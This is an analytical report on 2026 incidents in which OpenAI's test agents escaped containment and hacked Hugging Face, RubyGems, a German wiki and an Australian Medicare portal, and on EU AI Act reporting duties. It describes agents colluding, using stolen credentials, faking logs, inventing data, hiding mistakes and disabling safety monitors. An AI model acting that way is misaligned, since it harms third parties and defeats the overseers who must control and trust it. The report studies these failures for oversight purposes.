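Both groups accept that their gradings measure what developers publish, not what they do. The Future of Life Institute says it often cannot separate poor transparency from poor practice, and it does not grade spending on protection against model theft because companies rarely disclose it. Stelling and colleagues note that a company with strong safeguards and little documentation may score below one with weak safeguards and a thorough policy. Amazon, for instance, led on measures against theft partly because it described them over nearly three pages and named its encryption standards.

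There is some direct evidence for the objection. Google DeepMind and Meta had not published whistleblowing policies, but gave the institute some details of their arrangements through the survey. The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places in the index, and the four that did not took the bottom four. Better companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also supplies favourable evidence and is itself one of the index's indicators. For example, some of the gap between Z.ai and xAI could be due to Z.ai completing the survey.

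OpenAI also went further than it had promised in its framework when it announced that Astra might be Critical. Confidential submissions to regulators may contain other good work that graders never see.

But public documents can also overstate practice. xAI promised evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. The institute's reviewers judged Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but found that the company had enforced a non-disparagement agreement and suppressed dissent in other ways. The objection therefore makes the scores less certain but does not show that they are too low.

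A company may have good reasons to hide how it guards its models or exactly which biological tasks it tests, but it is harder to justify hiding who can stop a launch or whether an outsider audits the company. One purpose of a safety framework is to commit a company in advance to a decision it may later find inconvenient. If the commitment is private, the public cannot tell when the company breaks or changes it.

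Mistral made a different complaint. When asked about its last place, it told AFP that the index did not suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases *open models*, which anyone can download and modify. The complaint has some merit, because some standard safeguards, such as banning users, do not work when people run a model on their own computers. But the developer cannot recall such a model, which makes a written assessment before release more important. Mistral could have explained what it does instead in the survey, but it did not respond.

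Even a high score would not establish that safeguards work. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework contained a commitment, and noted that a company could earn credit for thresholds set too high to catch a dangerous model. The scores also become outdated quickly. Stelling and colleagues rated version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which still contained the pledge to pause, and the institute stopped collecting evidence the month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

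The institute also has to assume that official company reports are true. When its panel graded Anthropic in June, the company had not yet disclosed the gap in its contractor platforms' filters, so the experts could not have known that the February risk report omitted it.

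## The Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI reported to the EU

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an American company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. The breach came too late to affect either grading. OpenAI disclosed it, told the AI Office and let outside researchers study what the agents had done. Lawyers still disagree about whether the AI Act required a report, because the agents were being tested and most ran on a model that OpenAI never released.

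### From the attack to the published reports

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. It had switched off the filters that normally block such work, to see what the models could do, and it meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another. According to OpenAI's later technical report, 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found one another, improvised a message board and got onto the internet.

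| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its cyber tests after a security problem |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and begin to coordinate |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to odd activity in its own research systems |
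| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible, tells Hugging Face and starts containing them |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the internal model that did most of the damage |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets, took credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data to public pages. They got from one worker to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

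OpenAI did not detect the attack while it was happening. On 20 July, staff following up the previous day's alert found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of the credentials because of the break-in (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). The discovery makes 20 July the likely date on which OpenAI became aware that its models were involved, which matters for the reporting rules.

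*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) says that OpenAI also disclosed the events to the AI Office, but it is unclear when. OpenAI's account of its initial response covers its dealings with Hugging Face, outside advisers and a software maker, but does not mention the AI Office. If the Code's five-day deadline for cyber breaches applied, the initial report was due on 25 July. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, complained that month that "we learned of it from a corporate blog" (The Next Web, *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*). But he sits in the Parliament, so the AI Office may have known before he did.

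It is also unclear whether OpenAI filed a formal serious incident report or only informed the office. If it contacted the office in July, the office could not yet have fined it for failing to report. The office has since sent OpenAI a formal request for information, according to Euronews.

### The warning signs from May to July

There were signs of this behaviour in May, when agents in training runs began using a shared internal service to leave messages for one another. By 26 May, some had used it to reach the internet. Around then, an internal team saw an agent using the service as a message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not explain what the team did about this. Its later investigation found that on the same day, agents had also used other people's leaked credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face, though it has no evidence linking this to the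 July attack.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the shared service as a message board and as a route to other systems. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

A week later, the agents' heavy use knocked the service offline. On 5 July, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. This time OpenAI took the service down, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and notified the software's maker. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

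Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI's report suggests why. The people who led incident response in early July did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although colleagues had seen it in May and June. The fixes made on 5 and 6 July mainly addressed flaws in the service and its credentials, but the larger problem was that agents kept looking for ways around their restrictions and helping one another find them. OpenAI also concedes that this behaviour did not fit its existing categories of safety and security incidents. It is now writing rules on which behaviours staff must escalate and who can stop a test.

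The setting probably made things worse. A cyber test is supposed to produce hacking, so an alert about hacking is easy to explain away.

OpenAI says that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. That is fair for May, when the evidence was scattered, but too lenient for 5 July. Responders knew that day that an internal service had lost its defences during tests of hacking ability, and OpenAI resumed those tests two days later.

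OpenAI also says that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but an alert reached the right people on 27 June, and they let the run continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity unless they can quickly show that an alert is false, which addresses that failure more directly.

If the agents had stopped at OpenAI's own systems, the events up to 5 July would have been a near miss, which OpenAI had no duty to report. The authorities might then never have learned of those events, which were the best warning anyone had of the attack on Hugging Face.

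### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, to investigate how the agents had behaved. Their report is 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days between 29 July and 16 August. They received more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

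The investigators used this material to establish for themselves that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time. Agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

The investigators also disagreed with OpenAI about the motive. OpenAI wrote that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. OpenAI had not implemented the check, so as far as METR understands, the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. A root cause analysis based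 only on OpenAI's explanation would have missed this motive.

Other findings are less certain. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read them. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. The agents had also tried to falsify their own records. The investigators estimated that over 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, though all those they found were small tests and easy to spot. They saw no case of an agent successfully altering its logs afterwards, but could not rule it out. Regulators who ask for logs after an incident like this may face the same problem, because the records come partly from the agents under investigation.

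For understanding how OpenAI handles incidents, the more important limits came from the terms of access. OpenAI restricted the scope to 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators saw only one transcript from before the service was rebuilt on 6 July. The scope excluded the training incidents in May, the later intrusions into OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. Readers therefore have to take OpenAI's word for what staff knew in May and June, why they let the tests continue and when they first suspected their own agents. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers, so its involvement is weaker evidence than an independent review.

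OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from METR's report, and it allowed at most thirty direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. It also admits that it feared discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some of its judgement calls in drafting and editing, but it stands by its findings.

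One reader of the LessWrong forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* objected that OpenAI had demanded extremely restrictive terms and then taken full credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes in the US. The criticism of the terms is fair. But OpenAI had planned only a two-day visit and invited the team back twice, the second time to fill gaps the team had pointed out in the data, which it would have had little reason to do if it wanted only the credit.

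According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, ideally with independent researchers leading the investigations or at least reviewing the results.

### Whether the models were on the market

Bastians and Herbosch hold that the breach was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that some lawyers read the Act more narrowly and think its research exemption covers testing.

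The exemption, in Article 2(8), applies only until a model reaches the market, and it does not cover real-world testing. MLex (2026) reported in September that lawmakers and legal experts were asking whether the Act needed updating, because it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes a supposedly contained test and affects real systems.

The case for exempting the internal research model looks strong. OpenAI says it never intended to release the model and only a small number of staff used it, for research. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, which is mainly about a different incident, also points out that Article 55's duties begin once a model is on the market, and this model was never put on the market.

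The AI Office could reply that OpenAI's internal use of the model was essential to its products, which the Commission would count as placing the model on the market. METR did not investigate whether the research model had contributed to OpenAI's products, for example by generating training data for them. The office could also argue that the research model was only a further-trained version of one already on sale, if the two shared a base. OpenAI redacted some details of how it trained and used the model, so outsiders cannot tell whether either argument would work.

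The exemption fits GPT-5.6 Sol much less well, since METR describes Sol as publicly deployed. Assuming that customers in the EU could already use Sol by 11 July, OpenAI was testing a model it had already released. OpenAI might answer that nobody could buy the version it tested, because the filters were off. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes the attackers as "systems not yet available to the public". But Article 55 binds the provider of a *model*, and the filters belong to the system around it, so Sol is the same model with or without them.

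Sol's part in the breach was small. By METR's percentages, about 35 of the 700 attacking agents would have run on it. OpenAI says that one Sol agent repeated an attack that other agents had devised and ran code on a Hugging Face worker, another copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one, and a third read ten protected rows. But the Act counts indirect harm and sets no minimum share of the blame. If OpenAI had to report what Sol did, it would almost certainly have to cover the other 95% of the agents too, because the Code requires a report to describe the chain of events.

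It is difficult to argue that the exception for real-world testing removed the exemption for both models once the agents left their test environment, even though the attack took place in the real world. Article 3(57) of the Act defines real-world testing as the temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. OpenAI was trying to keep its testing inside the test environment.

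A better argument is that breaking into another company is not a "testing activity", even if it results from one. The exemption makes sense if a model in a laboratory cannot hurt anyone outside it, but here the model could. A court might accept this argument, but it would have to read a limit into the exemption that is not in the text.

### Which harm, and where it fell

Even if the breach falls within the Act because of Sol, it is a serious incident only if it led to one of the four harms in Article 3(49). Nobody died or fell ill, and OpenAI's account describes copied data and stolen credentials, not irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. That leaves harm to property and breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights.

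Hugging Face spent money investigating the intrusion and replacing its credentials, and it lost control of private code. It is doubtful that these losses amount to *serious* harm to property. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July about US state laws, considered the monetary harm limited.

The fundamental-rights route is more promising, because the agents may have exposed personal data. They used individual users' credentials, downloaded a file from one user's account and published rows from private datasets. If any of this was personal data about people in the EU, someone may have breached EU data protection law. But OpenAI does not say whose data the agents took or whether it was personal. The hack also doesn't prove that Hugging Face broke the law, since adequate security can still fail against a new kind of attack. The AI Office might therefore have to argue that OpenAI, rather than Hugging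 Face, handled the data unlawfully.

The breach fits the Code's class of serious cybersecurity breaches far better than it fits any of the Act's four harms, but it is unsettled whether a provider must report such a breach if it caused none of those harms. OpenAI's decision to notify the AI Office doesn't settle the question, because a cautious company may report an event even if it doesn't think it has to.

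Article 3(49) does not require the harm to occur in the EU, and OpenAI has duties under the Act because it offers models there. This matters because OpenAI is American, and Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, describes Hugging Face as American too. Only the fundamental-rights route requires a link to EU law, which can protect the data of people in the EU even when an American company holds it. OpenAI could argue that Article 55 exists to control risks to the EU market, so an attack by one American company's agents on another American company falls outside its purpose, but that argument is harder to sustain when the victim's platform has users across Europe.

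Bastians and Herbosch's conclusion about this breach is plausible but less certain than they suggest. It requires that Sol was already on the EU market, that its small part in the attack counts, and that the stolen data or the damage to Hugging Face meets a definition written for other harms. The broader view that the exemption covers all internal testing is hard to reconcile with its wording, which excludes models already on the market.

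Their warning about future incidents is much easier to defend. If OpenAI had tested only the internal research model that week, the attack might have gone much the same way and taken much the same data, since that model supplied about 95% of the agents and, by OpenAI's account, carried out the main chain of attacks. But the strongest argument for a duty to report would not have applied, and the AI Office would have had to rely on a broad reading of internal use or a narrow reading of the exemption.

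This would be a strange result for a law aimed at systemic risks. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told The Next Web that the breach was a warning shot on two of the four risks the Commission has identified, which include loss of control and offensive cyber operations. Arnold and Llerena expect developers' internal models to usually be more capable than their public ones, and note that companies may run them with fewer safeguards, especially in tests. The exemption therefore applies most clearly to some of the models most likely to cause such an incident.

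Requiring developers to report whatever they find in tests gives them a reason to look less hard for dangerous capabilities, which regulators want them to look for. That is a reasonable argument for exempting tests from reporting. Arnold and Llerena take it seriously, but they would instead set minimum requirements for assessments and keep reports light and confidential. A duty limited to tests that affect outsiders would discourage testing even less, because a developer could test as aggressively as it liked and would owe the AI Office a report only if its agents got into somebody else's systems.

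## The German wiki and RubyGems incidents

OpenAI announced its own part in the Hugging Face breach, but it was the Nightingale Collective, a small group of independent researchers, that made two earlier episodes public in September 2026. In one, OpenAI's agents filled a German wiki with messages to one another. In the other, they flooded RubyGems, a registry for sharing Ruby code packages. Both appear to have done less damage than the Hugging Face breach, and people disagree about whether OpenAI had to report either.

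### Thousands of agents on a dormant wiki

DseWiki is a largely dormant German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. According to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*, the agents had permission to read the site but not to post on it. They found a way to post anyway and used the wiki to trade answers to a timed test.

The researchers (Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen) published their report on 4 September. They counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents between 11 May and 2 July, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*. tbreak reports that the agents tried to edit a cluster of German wikis on 11 May but did not succeed until 24 May.

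According to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison, a human moderator noticed the spam on 2 June and cleaned it up. Activity surged on 16 June, and the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. By 19 June, they had worked out the order in which the moderator was deleting pages and were making backup copies to survive the deletions. Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a final burst on 1 and 2 July.

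Willison presumes that it stopped because OpenAI shut the agents down, which would mean someone at the company knew in June that something was wrong. But the test may simply have ended. There is stronger evidence that OpenAI knew later. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks and said nothing.

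OpenAI confirmed its role after the researchers published. It said it had stayed silent because the activity did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI also disputed some of the researchers' interpretations and said it had worked in good faith with outside experts, according to Bénin Web TV's *OpenAI : l’UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné*.

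The first reason has some merit, because posting on a wiki open to everyone is much less serious than breaking into a company's servers. But the researchers say some agents also tried to exploit security flaws in the site. And the agents had broken OpenAI's rules weeks before they got into Hugging Face, whatever the wiki's rules were.

The second reason is weaker, because outsiders can learn from repeats of known behaviour how common it is and whether the fixes are working. In this case, the incident described as a repeat also happened first, so reporting it would have shown that the agents' coordination had spread to other people's sites well before July.

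### What the agents did on RubyGems

A week later, on 11 September, three of the four researchers published a second report. RubyGems had received a flood of malicious packages in May and did not know who was behind it. According to TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure*, the uploads began on 5 May and passed 2,000 on 11 and 12 May. RubyGems closed new registrations for four days to stop the uploads.

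The packages made the servers of RubyDoc, a related documentation service, run the agents' code and fetch web pages. Most of the pages were public documents from UK local government, such as council meeting papers. The researchers also say that on 12 May the agents tried to use a previously unknown flaw to steal the keys users need to publish packages.

There was strong evidence that the agents were OpenAI's even before the company responded. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, hundreds of packages had "oai" in their name or listed author, and the agents had opened 49 of the same files as the wiki agents. OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". Engadget's *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident* reports that OpenAI told The Wall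 Street Journal it had asked the agents to fill in spreadsheets and write reports. These tasks were benign, but that is little evidence about the methods the agents chose.

Whether the agents attempted a theft remains in dispute. OpenAI says it could not confirm that its agents tried to exploit security flaws, which is not a denial. The RubyGems team told the researchers that the route was viable, which makes the allegation more credible, but it found no evidence in extensive reviews that anyone had used it. The researchers accept that finding, though they cannot entirely rule out a theft.

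The researchers understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told them it was responsible. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, saw two possible explanations and thought both were bad. Either OpenAI still could not find the attack in its own logs, two months after the Hugging Face incident, or it knew and chose not to tell the victim. Under Article 55, if the event was a serious incident at all, the first would be a failure to keep track of it and the second a failure to report it. OpenAI says it is still reviewing what its agents did during training and evaluation, which fits the first explanation somewhat better.

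The list may be incomplete. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers kept finding more sites where agents had gathered.

### Did OpenAI report the wiki to the EU?

Press reports conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident to the Commission. On Monday 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said, while discussing the wiki, "I can confirm that we have received an incident report from OpenAI" (Swissinfo carries the remark in Spanish). Several outlets, including Reuters in CNA's *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*, took him to mean a report about the wiki. But on 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach but not the wiki incident.

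Regnier's quoted words fit both accounts because he never named the incident reported. He had just mentioned several recent cases of AI systems getting out of control, and OpenAI had already notified the AI Office about one of them, the Hugging Face incident. For its claim about the wiki, Euractiv links to its own earlier article, whose headline quotes Regnier's remark that incident reports are "not just a tick-box". Both accounts therefore seem to come from the same statement, so the number of outlets that repeated one of them is little evidence that it is correct.

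The context favours Reuters's account, since a spokesperson who mentions a report when asked about a wiki would normally mean a report on the wiki. But Euractiv wrote later, carefully separated the three incidents and was in touch with the Commission about which of them OpenAI had reported. Its account also fits OpenAI's public position that the wiki was not a security incident. Both accounts could be partly right if OpenAI mentioned the wiki in a report about Hugging Face.

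Public evidence therefore shows only that the Commission had at least one incident report from OpenAI by 7 September. Euractiv's account is somewhat more likely to be right about the wiki, but only the Commission or OpenAI can settle the question.

Regnier declined to say when the report arrived, and cash.ch, which carried Reuters' German story, also said he had left the timing open. Regnier did not call it a *serious* incident report or name a provision of the Act. Hennis (2026) noticed the missing provision but still used the phrase in his headline, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. Nobody has shown that OpenAI reported the wiki as a serious incident.

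If the wiki incident did count as serious harm to property, even a prompt reaction to the researchers' report might have missed the Code's 15-day deadline. That deadline would have passed on 29 August if OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident three weeks before 4 September.

The confusion also reached American politics. Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who has campaigned on AI regulation, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU, and whether this proved the need for mandatory rules. His question is somewhat weaker if OpenAI had not reported the wiki to the EU either.

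The record on RubyGems is firmer because a Commission spokesperson discussed that incident by name with Euractiv. As of 18 September, the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but the company had not submitted a formal incident report. OpenAI may have filed one since.

### Whether either event was a serious incident

Euractiv's article first treats a report on the RubyGems incident as required by EU rules, then says the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before it has to be reported. The second statement is safer. The table compares what is publicly known with each kind of harm in Article 3(49).

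| Kind of harm | DseWiki | RubyGems |
|---|---|---|
| Death or serious harm to health | None known | None known |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | No | Very unlikely, since registrations reopened after four days |
| Breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | None known | Possible if agents obtained users' keys or personal data |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | Disputed | Arguable, but doubtful |

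Although RubyGems is arguably critical infrastructure, given how much software depends on registries like it, the disruption was reversible and most users would not have noticed it. OffSeq's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations*, a notice from the time, says that existing users could still install and publish packages throughout.

The case for an infringement of fundamental rights is stronger for RubyGems than for the wiki, because a stolen key could have given the agents access to someone's account and perhaps to personal data that EU law protects. But that case holds only if the agents actually stole a key, and the RubyGems team found no sign that they did. The documents the agents did collect were already public.

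Readers differ most over harm to property. Hennis thought that agents' chatter on a dormant wiki was far from serious harm to property. By contrast, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, classes the unauthorised control of the site as harm to property and disruption of a virtual community. The entry is weak authority because an AI system generated its text, which puts the events in the wrong year, and the OECD warns readers not to treat it as the organisation's official view.

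Still, the two readings are partly compatible. The wiki's community lost control of its pages for a while, and a volunteer had to clean them up, which can fairly be called harm. But the Act requires *serious* harm, and nothing published about the wiki suggests lasting damage or large costs, so Hennis's argument is stronger.

The RubyGems incident comes closer to the threshold. Staff spent hours fighting the attack, the registry turned away new users for four days, and another service's machines ran code their owners had not approved. This might count as serious because of how many people rely on the registry. The argument against is that there is little sign of lasting loss, since RubyGems removed the malicious packages and no existing package was compromised. That argument seems stronger on present evidence, but the other view is not unreasonable.

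The Code also sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. The Next Web observed that an agent-filled wiki does not fit cleanly under either that deadline or the Code's deadlines for serious harm. The RubyGems incident fits the five-day deadline much better, because the agents ran code on someone else's servers. If the AI Office treats such breaches as reportable in their own right, OpenAI may have owed it a report within five days of learning that its agents were responsible.

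The choice of category therefore affects whether OpenAI was already late when Euractiv published. If the company first learned of its role from the researchers' report on 11 September, a report on a cybersecurity breach would have been due on 16 September, two days before Euractiv's article, and a report on harm to property on 26 September. If OpenAI had known since the summer, both deadlines would have passed before the article appeared. If the agents ran only on unreleased models, OpenAI could argue, as it could over Hugging Face, that the Act's research exemption covered them.

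The attempted key theft was probably a near miss, which on its own would not need an incident report. If it had worked, the agents could have published packages under other people's names, and programmers who trusted those names might have installed them.

Hennis also pointed out that the Code's list of monitoring methods already included a way to find the wiki activity before anyone found it. The list covers public forums and software repositories, the two kinds of site involved here. The researchers identified both swarms from traces the agents had left in public. OpenAI could have looked for the same traces, and it had the advantage of its own logs to compare them with.

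Euractiv suggested that OpenAI may be reading the duty to report "serious incidents" relatively narrowly, since the one incident it is known to have reported also appears to be the worst. That explanation is plausible for the wiki, where OpenAI has said publicly that it saw no security incident. OpenAI may not have known about the RubyGems incident. The AI Office cannot easily call the narrow reading a breach while the reporting threshold is this unclear.

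### OpenAI's misalignment reporting framework

OpenAI responded to the criticism by writing its own rules. After the wiki report, it said on X that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which a model departs from its intended goals, instructions or safety constraints.

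Actual harm is not a condition, so the framework covers far more than Article 3(49) does. A model that hides a mistake from a user can qualify. The process starts when any employee flags a possible case. Safety and alignment staff then assess what happened, what they still don't know, whether it affected anyone outside the company, and whether to disclose it. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, they assign each case to one of three tracks:

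| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure, with little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, which may include notifying third parties | No fixed target |

In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models*, OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". It had often waited until it could combine several cases in one report or add them to the system card for a new model. Under the framework, it intends to publish even when it has not fully explained or fixed the behaviour. This is an improvement because other developers can still learn what to look for from an unexplained case.

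### The six cases disclosed

OpenAI published six reports with the framework. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* and Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* describe them:

1. An unreleased model from the Astra family inserted instructions into the summaries it used to continue its own work, including one to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
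2. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol used its summaries to tell itself to conceal mistakes or misbehaviour. One agent that could not find some historical data proposed inventing plausible values and admitting it only if the user asked.
3. An internal model looking for revenue figures used access keys that other people had accidentally exposed online. One key worked but did not give it the figures, so it made them up.
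4. A model that had already answered a question about the sizes of lakes uploaded a file to the internet so that it would have a source to cite.
5. Models in training used an internal software repository as a message board and improved their answers with other agents' notes.
6. Agents building a spreadsheet together shared it through a public file-hosting site, although their task allowed only local files.

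The fifth case seems to overlap with the internal message board that OpenAI had already described in its Hugging Face report. Most of the others involve small deceptions or shortcuts. OpenAI warned that the reports do not show how often models misbehave, but it did give one rate, for the concealment in the second case. Its monitors detected this in 2.15% of the summaries they checked during Sol's training, compared with 0.27% during Astra's.

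OpenAI's old practice was slow. It discovered the first case on 9 August, 22 days after it happened, and published it 38 days after that. It discovered the misuse of exposed keys on about 25 May and published it nearly four months later. The oldest case dated from October 2025. These delays came before the new targets existed, so they did not breach them, but they provide a baseline for judging whether the targets make a difference.

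Mediafax also reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring classifies incidents like the spreadsheet upload as P0, its highest priority. The upload, as described, caused none of the harms in Article 3(49), so OpenAI can give an incident top priority internally without having to report it to the AI Office.

### What OpenAI still decides for itself

OpenAI committed to disclosing every case that meets the framework's criteria, including complicated ones. But its own senior safety and alignment leaders apply those criteria. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI plans to develop "more objective" criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators. OpenAI thus in effect admits that the present criteria leave much to judgement. An employee can flag a case but cannot make the company publish it, and outsiders will not normally learn of the cases it rejects.

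OpenAI also chooses which track a case goes on, and so whether it has a target date at all. This matters most when an incident affects outsiders. OpenAI said the Hugging Face breach would have gone on the slow track, which it reserves for complex investigations involving third parties. The wiki and RubyGems incidents could well have gone there too. The Code, by contrast, sets its shortest deadlines for some of the most serious harms. OpenAI could have borrowed the Code's idea of an initial report by promising a short early notice for slow-track cases and an explanation later.

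There are decent reasons to delay publishing an incident that involves other companies. A victim may need time to repair a flaw before the public hears of it, and an early account may be wrong. These reasons don't justify a delay in telling the victim or a regulator in confidence.

Publishing a case under the framework also does not satisfy any duty to report it to the AI Office. A separate OpenAI governance framework covers critical safety incidents and external reporting. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI was working on ways to report safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government.

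An early test of the new practice came on 3 and 6 October, when agents weakened or switched off monitoring alerts during two internal coding tasks, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*. OpenAI said that it did not yet have a satisfying explanation. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) carried its account on 21 October, at most 13 business days after the first event. That was much faster than the nearly four months OpenAI took over the exposed keys, but this incident was easier to disclose because it was internal and, by OpenAI's account, affected nobody outside the company.

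## Late notice of the Medicare intrusion and of test breaches at other developers

Article 55 requires a provider to report incidents to public authorities, but not to the organisation its model broke into. That organisation may need to know most urgently, because it can fix the weakness and check whether anyone else has used it. In 2026, several organisations learned that an AI agent had been inside their systems only when the developer told them, in one case almost three months after the intrusion.

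### An agent in the Medicare statistics portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. In June 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by the agency Services Australia and retrieved both public and non-public files.

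The harm seems to have been small. The portal holds aggregate statistics for researchers, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or kept its access. The agent did read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. Even if the portal had been in the EU, the intrusion would probably not have counted as a serious incident, because none of this clearly amounts to one of the four harms in Article 3(49).

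OpenAI's models had also visited three other Australian public websites. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said these visits appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. One of the sites was the Institute's, and his description looks too generous if the agent did try to get non-public data there.

### Three months from the intrusion to the prime minister's office

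Services Australia apparently did not notice the intrusion. OpenAI's security team had recorded it internally by 12 August, and e-mailed the agency at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September. Counted in Australian dates, that was 83 days after the intrusion. The dates usually given, 18 June for the intrusion and 10 September for the notice, are 84 days apart because the first is a US date and the second an Australian one.

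OpenAI sent the e-mail to an address the public can use to report security flaws. Agency staff first read it the following afternoon, during their daily check of the inbox. They started to verify the flaw on Monday 14 September and confirmed it the next day. The prime minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the intrusion nine days after OpenAI's e-mail.

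The news therefore took about 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI had not identified the intrusion for up to 54 of those days, and it then knew for at least 29 days while Services Australia did not. The news was within the Australian government for the last nine days, though OpenAI's choice of mailbox probably accounts for some of that delay.

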